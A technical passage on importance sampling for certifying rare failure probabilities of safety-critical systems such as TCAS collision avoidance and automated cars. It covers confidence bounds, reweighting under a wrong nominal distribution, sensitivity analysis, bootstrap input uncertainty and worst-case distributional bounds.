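The usual 95% interval assumes that the average of the weighted results is roughly normal, which may be untrue when a few weights dominate. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, give an upper limit that needs no such assumption. They start from the *empirical Bernstein inequality*, which limits how far the average of independent values between 0 and 1 can fall below its expected value, given their sample variance. Dividing each weighted result by the largest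 possible weight $W$ puts it in that range. With probability at least $1-\beta$,

$$\mu \le \hat\mu + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\,W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}$$

where $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted results. To keep $W$ finite, Dietrich and colleagues use a defensive mixture, so $W$ is 1 divided by the share of nominal runs.

One of the two test systems is a car with cruise control that must brake behind another car. Its failure probability is 0.845%. As the sample grew, the gap between the new limit and the true value shrank roughly in proportion to $1/N$, compared with $1/\sqrt N$ for the standard binomial limit from plain Monte Carlo. The faster rate cannot last, because a defensive mixture always leaves some variance, so the $1/\sqrt N$ term eventually dominates.

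The second system was a quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights. Its true failure probability was about 1.37%. With a million runs and a confidence of 99.9999%, the new limit was 1.38% and the binomial limit was 1.43%. Even a perfect proposal should give a limit about 0.02 percentage points above the true value with these settings, so the gap of about 0.01 points is probably due in part to luck or rounding. Both systems have failure probabilities of around one in a hundred, and plain Monte Carlo already works well at that level.

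For rarer failures, the last term becomes a serious obstacle. At 95% confidence it is about $8.6\,W/N$. In the forty-step example with 1,000 runs, the limit depends on what the tester is willing to assume:

- If only climbs can fail, no failing run has a weight above 0.00034, and the limit is a useful 4.0 in 100,000.
- If descents can fail too, the shifted proposal has no largest weight. A tester who still used 0.00034 would report 4.0 in 100,000 when the truth is 6.33.
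- With 10% nominal runs, $W$ is 10 and the limit is valid in both cases, but it is above 8%.

Reducing the last term to a tenth of the climb probability would take 27 million runs with this mixture. Plain Monte Carlo could set an upper limit about 10% above that probability with 8.5 million runs.

A better formula would help only a little, because a mode that the rest of the proposal misses can appear only among the nominal runs. By the rule of three, ruling out a missed mode of probability $m$ with 95% confidence takes about $3/m$ nominal runs. A guarantee against every failure mode therefore takes about as many runs as plain Monte Carlo. Any method that uses fewer runs must rely on an assumption about where failures lie. For example, Bai and colleagues prove that a similar interval is valid when it uses the largest weight from the covered region, but only if the missed modes are much less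 likely than the covered ones.

### The checks in order

The cheapest checks come first, since an error in the weights would make the later ones meaningless.

1. **Test the weight code.** Use a proposal very close to the nominal distribution and confirm that the weights average to 1.
2. **Relax the failure condition.** Make near misses count as failures until plain Monte Carlo gives a good estimate, then compare it with importance sampling. Look at the kinds of near miss as well as the total.
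3. **Weigh every known failure.** Compute the weights of failures from stress tests, earlier versions and incident reports. Add a component to the proposal for any failure whose weight is too large.
4. **Draw a fresh sample.** Fix the proposal and the number of runs in advance. Stopping when the standard error looks small favours samples that lack the large weights.
5. **Examine the failing runs.** Compute $n_f$ and the largest weight's share of the total. An $n_f$ below 100 usually means a relative error above 10%.
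6. **Repeat the whole study.** Start again from the search for failures, preferably with a different method, and compare the failure modes. If they differ, combine the proposals in a mixture and estimate again.
7. **State the limit on unknown failures.** If 50,000 nominal runs contain no failure outside the known modes, such failures could still have a probability of up to 6 in 100,000.

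## How the answer changes when the nominal distribution is wrong

The checks in the previous section all take the nominal distribution as given. Let $p$ be the nominal distribution that the tester uses and $p'$ the one that real operation follows. The importance weights correct for the choice of proposal but not for an error in $p$. More runs or a better proposal bring the estimate closer to $\mu$, the failure probability under $p$, but the failure probability in real operation is $\mu'$. If $p$ allows every failure that $p'$ does, the two differ by the factor

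$$\frac{\mu'}{\mu} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q^*}\!\left[\frac{p'(\tau)}{p(\tau)}\right]$$

where $q^*$ is the failure distribution under $p$. The size of the error therefore depends on how wrong $p$ is among failing runs. A model can describe ordinary encounters well and still be badly wrong there.

### Two small errors in the forty-step example

The forty-step example assumes independent pushes with a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 1.1, the threshold of 25.3 is only 3.64 standard deviations from the mean instead of 4. If the standard deviation is right but each push has a correlation of 0.1 with the next, 0.01 with the one after, and so on, the sum of the 40 pushes has a standard deviation of 6.97 instead of 6.32.

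| Real pushes | Failure probability | Compared with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 3.17 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Standard deviation 1.1 | 13.8 in 100,000 | 4.4 times |
| Correlation 0.1 | 14.3 in 100,000 | 4.5 times |
| Both | 49 in 100,000 | 15 times |

The tester's output is the same in all four cases, because neither the runs nor the weights depend on the real pushes. Increasing the number of runs from 1,000 to a million reduces the stated error from 6.7% to 0.2%, but the estimate is still too low by the same factor. Plain Monte Carlo has the same problem, since it draws from the same $p$.

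Rare failures are much more sensitive to such errors than common events. If an NMAC required a sum of only 6.3, which happens in 16% of encounters, the larger standard deviation would raise its probability by just 15%.

### Three encounter models for one avoidance system

The study of TCAS version 7.1 shows how much the nominal distribution matters for a real system. Version 7.1 improved the logic for reversing an advisory when an encounter gets worse. A weakness in the earlier logic probably contributed to the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. Version 7.1 also replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed", which some pilots had followed in the wrong direction, with "level off".

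Espindle and colleagues compared their results from the new US encounter model with earlier ones from a European model and from an older US model by MITRE, a research organisation. Each cell gives the risk ratio before and after the change in logic:

| Encounter model | Both aircraft respond | Intruder ignores its advisories | Intruder has no TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2008 | 1.61% → 1.59% | 9.85% → 9.61% | 12.46% → 12.29% |
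| European | 2.0% → 2.0% | 23.1% → 20.2% | 23.1% → 22.1% |
| US, MITRE | 2.3% → 2.3% | 9.0% → 7.7% | 9.3% → 9.8% |

The European and MITRE figures come from a study that tested only the new reversal logic, so the "before" values are the fairest way to compare all three models. These values range from 9.3% to 23.1% for an intruder without TCAS.

Pilot response matters even more. In the 2008 model, the risk ratio for TCAS version 7.1 is six times as high if the intruder ignores its advisories. As a share of the NMACs that would occur without TCAS, those it fails to prevent rise from 1.28% to 5.34%, and those it causes rise from 0.31% to 4.27%. Londner and Moss measured an average response rate of 56%. If that rate applied in every encounter, the risk ratio would be 5.1%.

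The 2008 model gives lower risk ratios than the European one, but its NMAC rates are higher:

| | US, 2008 | European |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per flight hour | 0.0163 | 0.0023 |
| NMAC probability per encounter without TCAS | 0.0030 | 0.0028 |
| NMACs per million flight hours without TCAS | 49 | 6.4 |
| NMACs per million flight hours if both aircraft have TCAS and respond | 0.8 | 0.13 |

The NMAC rate is about six times as high in US airspace, although the risk ratios alone would suggest that it is safer. Espindle and colleagues attribute the higher encounter rate to denser traffic and more aircraft flying under visual flight rules. The two teams also processed their radar data differently.

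Espindle and colleagues point to level flight as the reason for the lower US risk ratios. Between 60% and 75% of aircraft in US encounters fly level, compared with 35% to 55% in the European model, and TCAS tracks a level intruder more accurately. This can explain only part of the difference. In the US model, the risk ratio against intruders without TCAS is 10.81% if the intruder flies level and 16.10% if it does not, so even if no intruder flew level, the ratio would still be well below the European 23.1%. The rest must come from other differences, such as how sharply the intruders manoeuvre or what the ownship is doing.

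The comparison shows what would happen if a tester used one airspace's nominal distribution for the other, although the European model is not meant to describe the United States.

### Pilots who respond least where it matters most

As Londner and Moss found, giving every simulated pilot the same average response rate understates the risk ratio. A formula shows when this happens. For each encounter, let $n$ be the NMAC probability if the pilot does not respond, $b$ the reduction if the pilot does, and $r$ the probability of a response. Averaging over encounters gives

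$$P(\text{NMAC}) = \mathbb{E}[n - r\,b] = \mathbb{E}[n] - \mathbb{E}[r]\,\mathbb{E}[b] - \mathrm{Cov}(r,b)$$

A uniform response rate leaves out the last term. It therefore underestimates the risk when the covariance is negative, as it was in the simulations, and overestimates it when the covariance is positive.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Londner and Moss applied their pilot model only to encounters that began with a climb or descend advisory, which made up about 20% of the weighted encounters but 88% of the risk without TCAS. Some combinations of circumstances had no radar recordings, so the model used a response probability of 50% for them. Some of these combinations were common among the simulated encounters that would end in an NMAC without TCAS, so the result depends partly on that assumption.

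### Reweighting the same runs

A tester who doubts the nominal distribution can find out what another one would give without running the simulator again. Only the numerator of the weight changes:

$$\hat\mu' = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p'(\tau_i)}{q(\tau_i)}\,\mathbb{1}\{\tau_i\text{ fails}\} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(\tau_i)\,\frac{p'(\tau_i)}{p(\tau_i)}\,\mathbb{1}\{\tau_i\text{ fails}\}$$

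Safe runs still contribute nothing, so the tester needs to store disturbances only for the failing runs. Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues (2012), in *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis*, call this "reverse" importance sampling when the original runs come from plain Monte Carlo.

Reweighting works well for both errors in the forty-step example. With 1,000 runs from the upward-shifted proposal, reweighting to a standard deviation of 1.1 gives an expected estimate of 13.8 in 100,000 with a standard error of 10%. Reweighting to a correlation of 0.1 gives 14.3 in 100,000 with a standard error of about 8%. With correlation, the numerator of the weight must be the joint density of the 40 pushes, because the density of each push depends on the one before.

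The method also works for quantities whose distribution the tester did not originally change, provided the simulator recorded them. Suppose the simulated pilots responded with a probability of 66%, and the tester wants the failure probability for 50%. The tester multiplies the weight of each failing run by 0.50/0.66 if the pilot responded and by 0.50/0.34 if the pilot did not respond.

Reweighting has the same two limits as importance sampling. The old proposal must cover every failure possible under $p'$, and the variance must stay manageable. Lemaître and colleagues require the integral of the squared new density divided by the old density to be finite. In the example, this means a new standard deviation below 1.41, but the estimate becomes useless well before that. At 1.3, the theoretical standard error with 1,000 runs is 32 times the failure probability, because a few possible runs would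 have enormous weights. The tester then needs new runs from a wider proposal. The effective sample size of the failing runs, recomputed with the new weights, often gives a warning.

### Sensitivity to each parameter

Reweighting requires a specific alternative. To find out which parameters of the nominal distribution deserve the most attention, the tester can calculate how fast the failure probability changes with each one. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, give the formula for a parameter $\theta$:

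$$\frac{\partial \ln\mu}{\partial\theta} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q^*}\!\left[\frac{\partial \ln p(\tau)}{\partial\theta}\right] \approx \frac{\sum_{i\text{ fails}} w_i\,\partial \ln p(\tau_i)/\partial\theta}{\sum_{i\text{ fails}} w_i}$$

The derivative inside the brackets is the *score*. The sensitivity is the average score among failures, so the existing runs are again enough. In the forty-step example the averages can be computed exactly:

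| Parameter | Score of a run | Average among failures | Effect of raising the parameter by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean push | $\sum x_t$ | 26.7 | +30% |
| Standard deviation | $\sum (x_t^2 - 1)$ | 16.9 | +18% |
| Correlation of successive pushes | $\sum x_t x_{t+1}$ | 16.5 | +18% |

Errors in the mean affect the failure probability most. An average upward drift of 0.01 standard deviations per step, which hardly anyone would notice in a plot of the data, raises the failure probability by 30%.

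These are slopes, so they are accurate only for small changes. For a standard deviation of 1.1, the slope predicts a failure probability 2.7 times as high, but the true factor is 4.4. Lemaître and colleagues avoid this by replacing an input's distribution with the closest one that has a given new mean or variance, then reporting the relative change in the failure probability. However, their method assumes that the inputs are independent and changes them one at a time. Raising the standard deviation of a single push to 1.1 adds only 4.5% to the failure probability, so each of the 40 pushes looks harmless even though the same error in all of them has a large effect. The method also would not show the effect of a correlation between pushes.

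Dupuis and colleagues also derive limits on the sensitivity that do not require finding any failures. A standard statistical inequality, the Cramér–Rao bound, is no help here because it grows in proportion to $1/\sqrt\mu$. For the standard deviation in the example, it allows a sensitivity of up to about 1,600. Their own bound is

$$\frac{\partial \ln\mu}{\partial\theta} \le \inf_{\alpha>0}\frac{\ln \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\alpha\,\partial\ln p/\partial\theta}\big] - \ln\mu}{\alpha}$$

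which gives 56 for the standard deviation and 28.8 for the mean, compared with true values of 16.9 and 26.7. It holds for every failure condition with a probability of at least $\mu$. A tester can use it early on to identify parameters that cannot matter much, whatever the failures turn out to be.

### Carrying the uncertainty of the fit into the result

Parameters fitted to data have a known statistical error, and the tester can include it in the confidence interval. This part of the error is called *input uncertainty*. If $\hat\theta$ stands for the fitted parameters, the variance of the estimate has two parts:

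$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \mathrm{Var}_{\hat\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu\mid\hat\theta]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\theta}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu\mid\hat\theta)\big]$$

Simulation studies usually report the sampling error, which shrinks as the number of runs grows. Input uncertainty, the error that comes from estimating the nominal distribution, shrinks only with more data.

Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, combine reweighting with the *bootstrap*, a method that imitates the collection of new data:

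1. Draw a new data set of the original size, either by resampling the recordings or from the fitted distribution, and refit the parameters.
2. Reweight the stored runs with the new parameters to get a new failure probability.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

They tested the method on the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 5, with the mean and standard deviation estimated from data. A valid 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions:

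| Data points | Intervals with sampling error only | Intervals that include input uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8% | 94.3% |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 94.4% |
| 10,000 | 19.0% | 94.9% |

Even with 10,000 data points, the usual interval missed the true probability four times out of five. The valid intervals can be very wide, and with 100 data points their average width was 46 times that probability.

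Huang and colleagues then applied the method to a simulated car and 12,304 recorded cut-ins at about 30 metres per second. After 100,000 runs, the upper confidence limit for the crash probability was about 1.5 times as high when it accounted for input uncertainty as when it did not. Further runs would not have reduced this difference.

The sensitivities above show how much data the forty-step example would need. If the mean and standard deviation come from $k$ recorded pushes, their standard errors are $1/\sqrt{k}$ and $1/\sqrt{2k}$, and the resulting relative error of the failure probability is roughly

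$$\sqrt{\frac{26.7^2}{k}+\frac{16.9^2}{2k}} \approx \frac{29}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Estimating the nominal distribution well enough to keep the error in the failure probability to 10% takes about 86,000 recorded pushes, or 2,100 recorded encounters. Reducing the sampling error to 10% takes about 450 simulation runs. With 1,000 recorded pushes, the estimated failure probability is uncertain by a factor of 2.5 in either direction at one standard error.

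If reweighting fails and the simulator is too slow for new runs, a tester can run the bootstrap on a surrogate of the simulator, as *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (2020) does. That method also measures how much of the total uncertainty comes from the input data, so the tester can judge whether more computing would help.

### Tails that the data do not show

The 2,100 encounters would probably contain no failures, since the expected number is 0.07. They are enough only because the example assumes that the pushes follow a normal distribution, and the bootstrap relies on the same assumption. The cut-in study modeled the reciprocal of the gap with an exponential distribution instead of the heavier-tailed Pareto distribution that Zhao and colleagues had fitted. The bootstrap interval does not account for the difference between these two choices.

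Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, study how much such errors matter when a failure means that a sum of independent terms exceeds a threshold, as in the forty-step example. The effect of the errors depends on how a large sum usually arises. If the terms have light tails, like the normal distribution, each contributes a little. If they have heavy tails, which fall off like a power of the distance, a single huge term usually causes the failure, and that term is probably larger than any value in the data.

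The first experiment cut off the top 0.1% of each term's distribution, in cases where the failure probability was near 1 in 100,000. When the terms were heavy-tailed (Student's t-distributions with 2.5 or 4 degrees of freedom), the cut removed nearly all of the failure probability. The same cut in the forty-step example would lower the failure probability by only about a fifth.

Another experiment, with sums of ten terms, used the recorded values themselves as the input distribution. A thousand recorded values were enough for rough estimates when the terms had light tails. Heavy-tailed terms needed about a million for similar accuracy, and with fewer the estimates were usually far too low. The bootstrap did not reveal this problem, because a resampled data set never contains a value larger than the largest one recorded. Fitting the tail with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima,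 helped somewhat but could introduce its own bias.

Their most practical suggestion is to estimate how heavy the tail is before trusting the interval. If the tail is heavy, they recommend many more data points than $1/\mu$. For a failure probability of one in a billion, nobody has that much data, so the estimate will depend on an assumption about the tail.

### Worst-case bounds over nearby distributions

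Instead of trusting one nominal distribution, a tester can ask for the highest failure probability among all distributions close to it. Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, measure closeness by the *Wasserstein distance*, which treats a distribution as a pile of sand. Moving an amount $m$ of probability over a distance $d$ costs $m\,d^2$, and the total cost may not exceed $\delta^2$. The worst case spends this budget on the safe runs nearest to failure and moves them just into the failure region. The worst-case probability is therefore the nominal probability of being within some distance $u$ of failure, where $u$ is the distance at which the budget runs out:

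$$\mu_{\text{worst}} = P_p\big(d(\tau)\le u\big), \qquad \mathbb{E}_p\big[d(\tau)^2\,\mathbb{1}\{d(\tau)\le u\}\big]=\delta^2$$

Such a bound is extremely loose for rare failures. In the forty-step example, $\delta$ must be at least 0.632 to include a standard deviation of 1.1 at every step. The worst-case failure probability is then 8.3%, about 600 times the 13.8 in 100,000 that a standard deviation of 1.1 produces. With $\delta$ reduced to 0.01, the bound is still 14 times the original estimate, even though this excludes a standard deviation above 1.0016 at every step.

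Ahn and colleagues prove that this looseness is general for normal inputs. If failure lies $r$ standard deviations away, the nominal probability falls roughly like $e^{-r^2/2}$, but the worst case falls no faster than about $\delta^2/r^2$. The power of 2 comes from the squared distance in the transport cost. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and $f$-divergence* (2021) likewise finds, for heavy-tailed models, that the exponent in the distance determines how heavy the worst-case tail is. The bound therefore depends partly on the choice of exponent, which has nothing to do with aircraft or cars. Ahn and colleagues' importance sampling method computes the bound very precisely but does not make it tighter.

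Bounds based on density ratios are less extreme. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) uses the Rényi divergence, which is built from averages of powers of $p'/p$, to bound rare-event probabilities under a wrong model. A simple bound of this type follows from Hölder's inequality. For any $\alpha>1$,

$$\mu' \le \Big(\mathbb{E}_p\big[(p'/p)^\alpha\big]\Big)^{1/\alpha}\,\mu^{\,1-1/\alpha}$$

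For a standard deviation of 1.1, the best choice of $\alpha$ is about 3.3, and the bound is 280 in 100,000. The bound is 20 times the true value because the inequality has to hold for every equally rare failure condition. The inequality also gives no finite bound if the real distribution has much heavier tails than the model.

For most studies, reweighting over a limited range of plausible parameters is more useful. If the standard deviation could be anywhere from 1 to 1.1 and the correlation anywhere from 0 to 0.1, the worst combination gives a failure probability of 49 in 100,000. This limit is much tighter than the general bounds, but it covers only the kinds of error that the tester thought to include.

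### Comparison with operational data

Operational data rarely contain failures, but they contain many milder events whose frequency the nominal distribution should predict. In the forty-step example, the pushes should add up to 12.6 or more in 2.3% of encounters. If the pushes actually have a standard deviation of 1.1 or a correlation of 0.1, the share is about 3.5%. With around 1,500 recorded encounters, either difference would be about three standard errors. Comparing only individual pushes would reveal the wrong standard deviation but not the correlation, so the tester should compare whole encounters too.

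Espindle and colleagues compared the US model with 10,702 aircraft tracks from real encounters in which TCAS had issued an advisory. Below 18,000 feet, between 60% and 70% of the aircraft were flying level, similar to the share in the model. The recordings came from busy airports and included few encounters at high altitude, so they test the model mainly near the ground.

Espindle and colleagues tried to recreate 518 encounters recorded near Boston in which TCAS had told a pilot to adjust the vertical speed. Of the 493 with enough data to simulate, 254 produced no advisory in any of five simulated attempts. Only about a quarter of the encounters gave an advisory of the right type at about the right time. Espindle and colleagues suggest that slightly varying the smoothed radar tracks might reproduce more of them. For now, it is unclear whether the mismatch comes from the tracks, the sensor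 model or the simulated logic.

### Whether comparisons between systems are safer

Some testers conclude that absolute failure probabilities are too uncertain to use, and that only comparisons between systems are reliable. There is a good argument for this. If systems A and B face the same wrong nominal distribution, their true ratio is

$$\frac{\mu'_A}{\mu'_B} = \frac{\mu_A}{\mu_B}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}_{q^*_A}[p'/p]}{\mathbb{E}_{q^*_B}[p'/p]}$$

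The errors cancel if the last fraction is 1, which happens, for example, when both systems fail in the same encounters. An error in the encounter rate always cancels.

Other errors cancel only partly in the ratio of two systems' failure probabilities. Suppose a better avoidance system in the forty-step example fails only when the pushes add up to at least 28.5. Its failure probability is 10.7% of the original system's under the assumed distribution, and 15.5% if the real standard deviation is 1.1. The new system is still safer. The ratio has risen by a factor of 1.4, while the failure probabilities have risen by factors of 4.4 for the original system and 6.3 for the new one.

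The TCAS results also agree across encounter models when the difference between systems is large. In all three models, TCAS prevents more than three quarters of NMACs, and the new reversal logic performs better than the old when the intruder ignores its advisories. But when the intruder has no TCAS, the new logic lowers the risk ratio by 4% in the European model and raises it by 5% in the MITRE model. The altitude reports were coarser in the MITRE runs, which may account for some of the disagreement.

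A wrong pilot model can also reverse the ranking of two collision avoidance logics. Londner and Moss describe an encounter in which a climb would be slightly safer than a descent if pilots always obeyed. In reality, pilots follow descend advisories more often than climb advisories, so the logic that chooses the descent may prevent more collisions. A pilot model with the same response rate for both advisories would rank the logic that chooses the climb higher.

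A comparison between two systems is more trustworthy than an absolute probability, but a small difference needs testing under several plausible nominal distributions. Espindle and colleagues varied the pilot response rate from 0 to 100% and found that keeping TCAS version 7.0 carried more risk than upgrading to version 7.1 at every rate.
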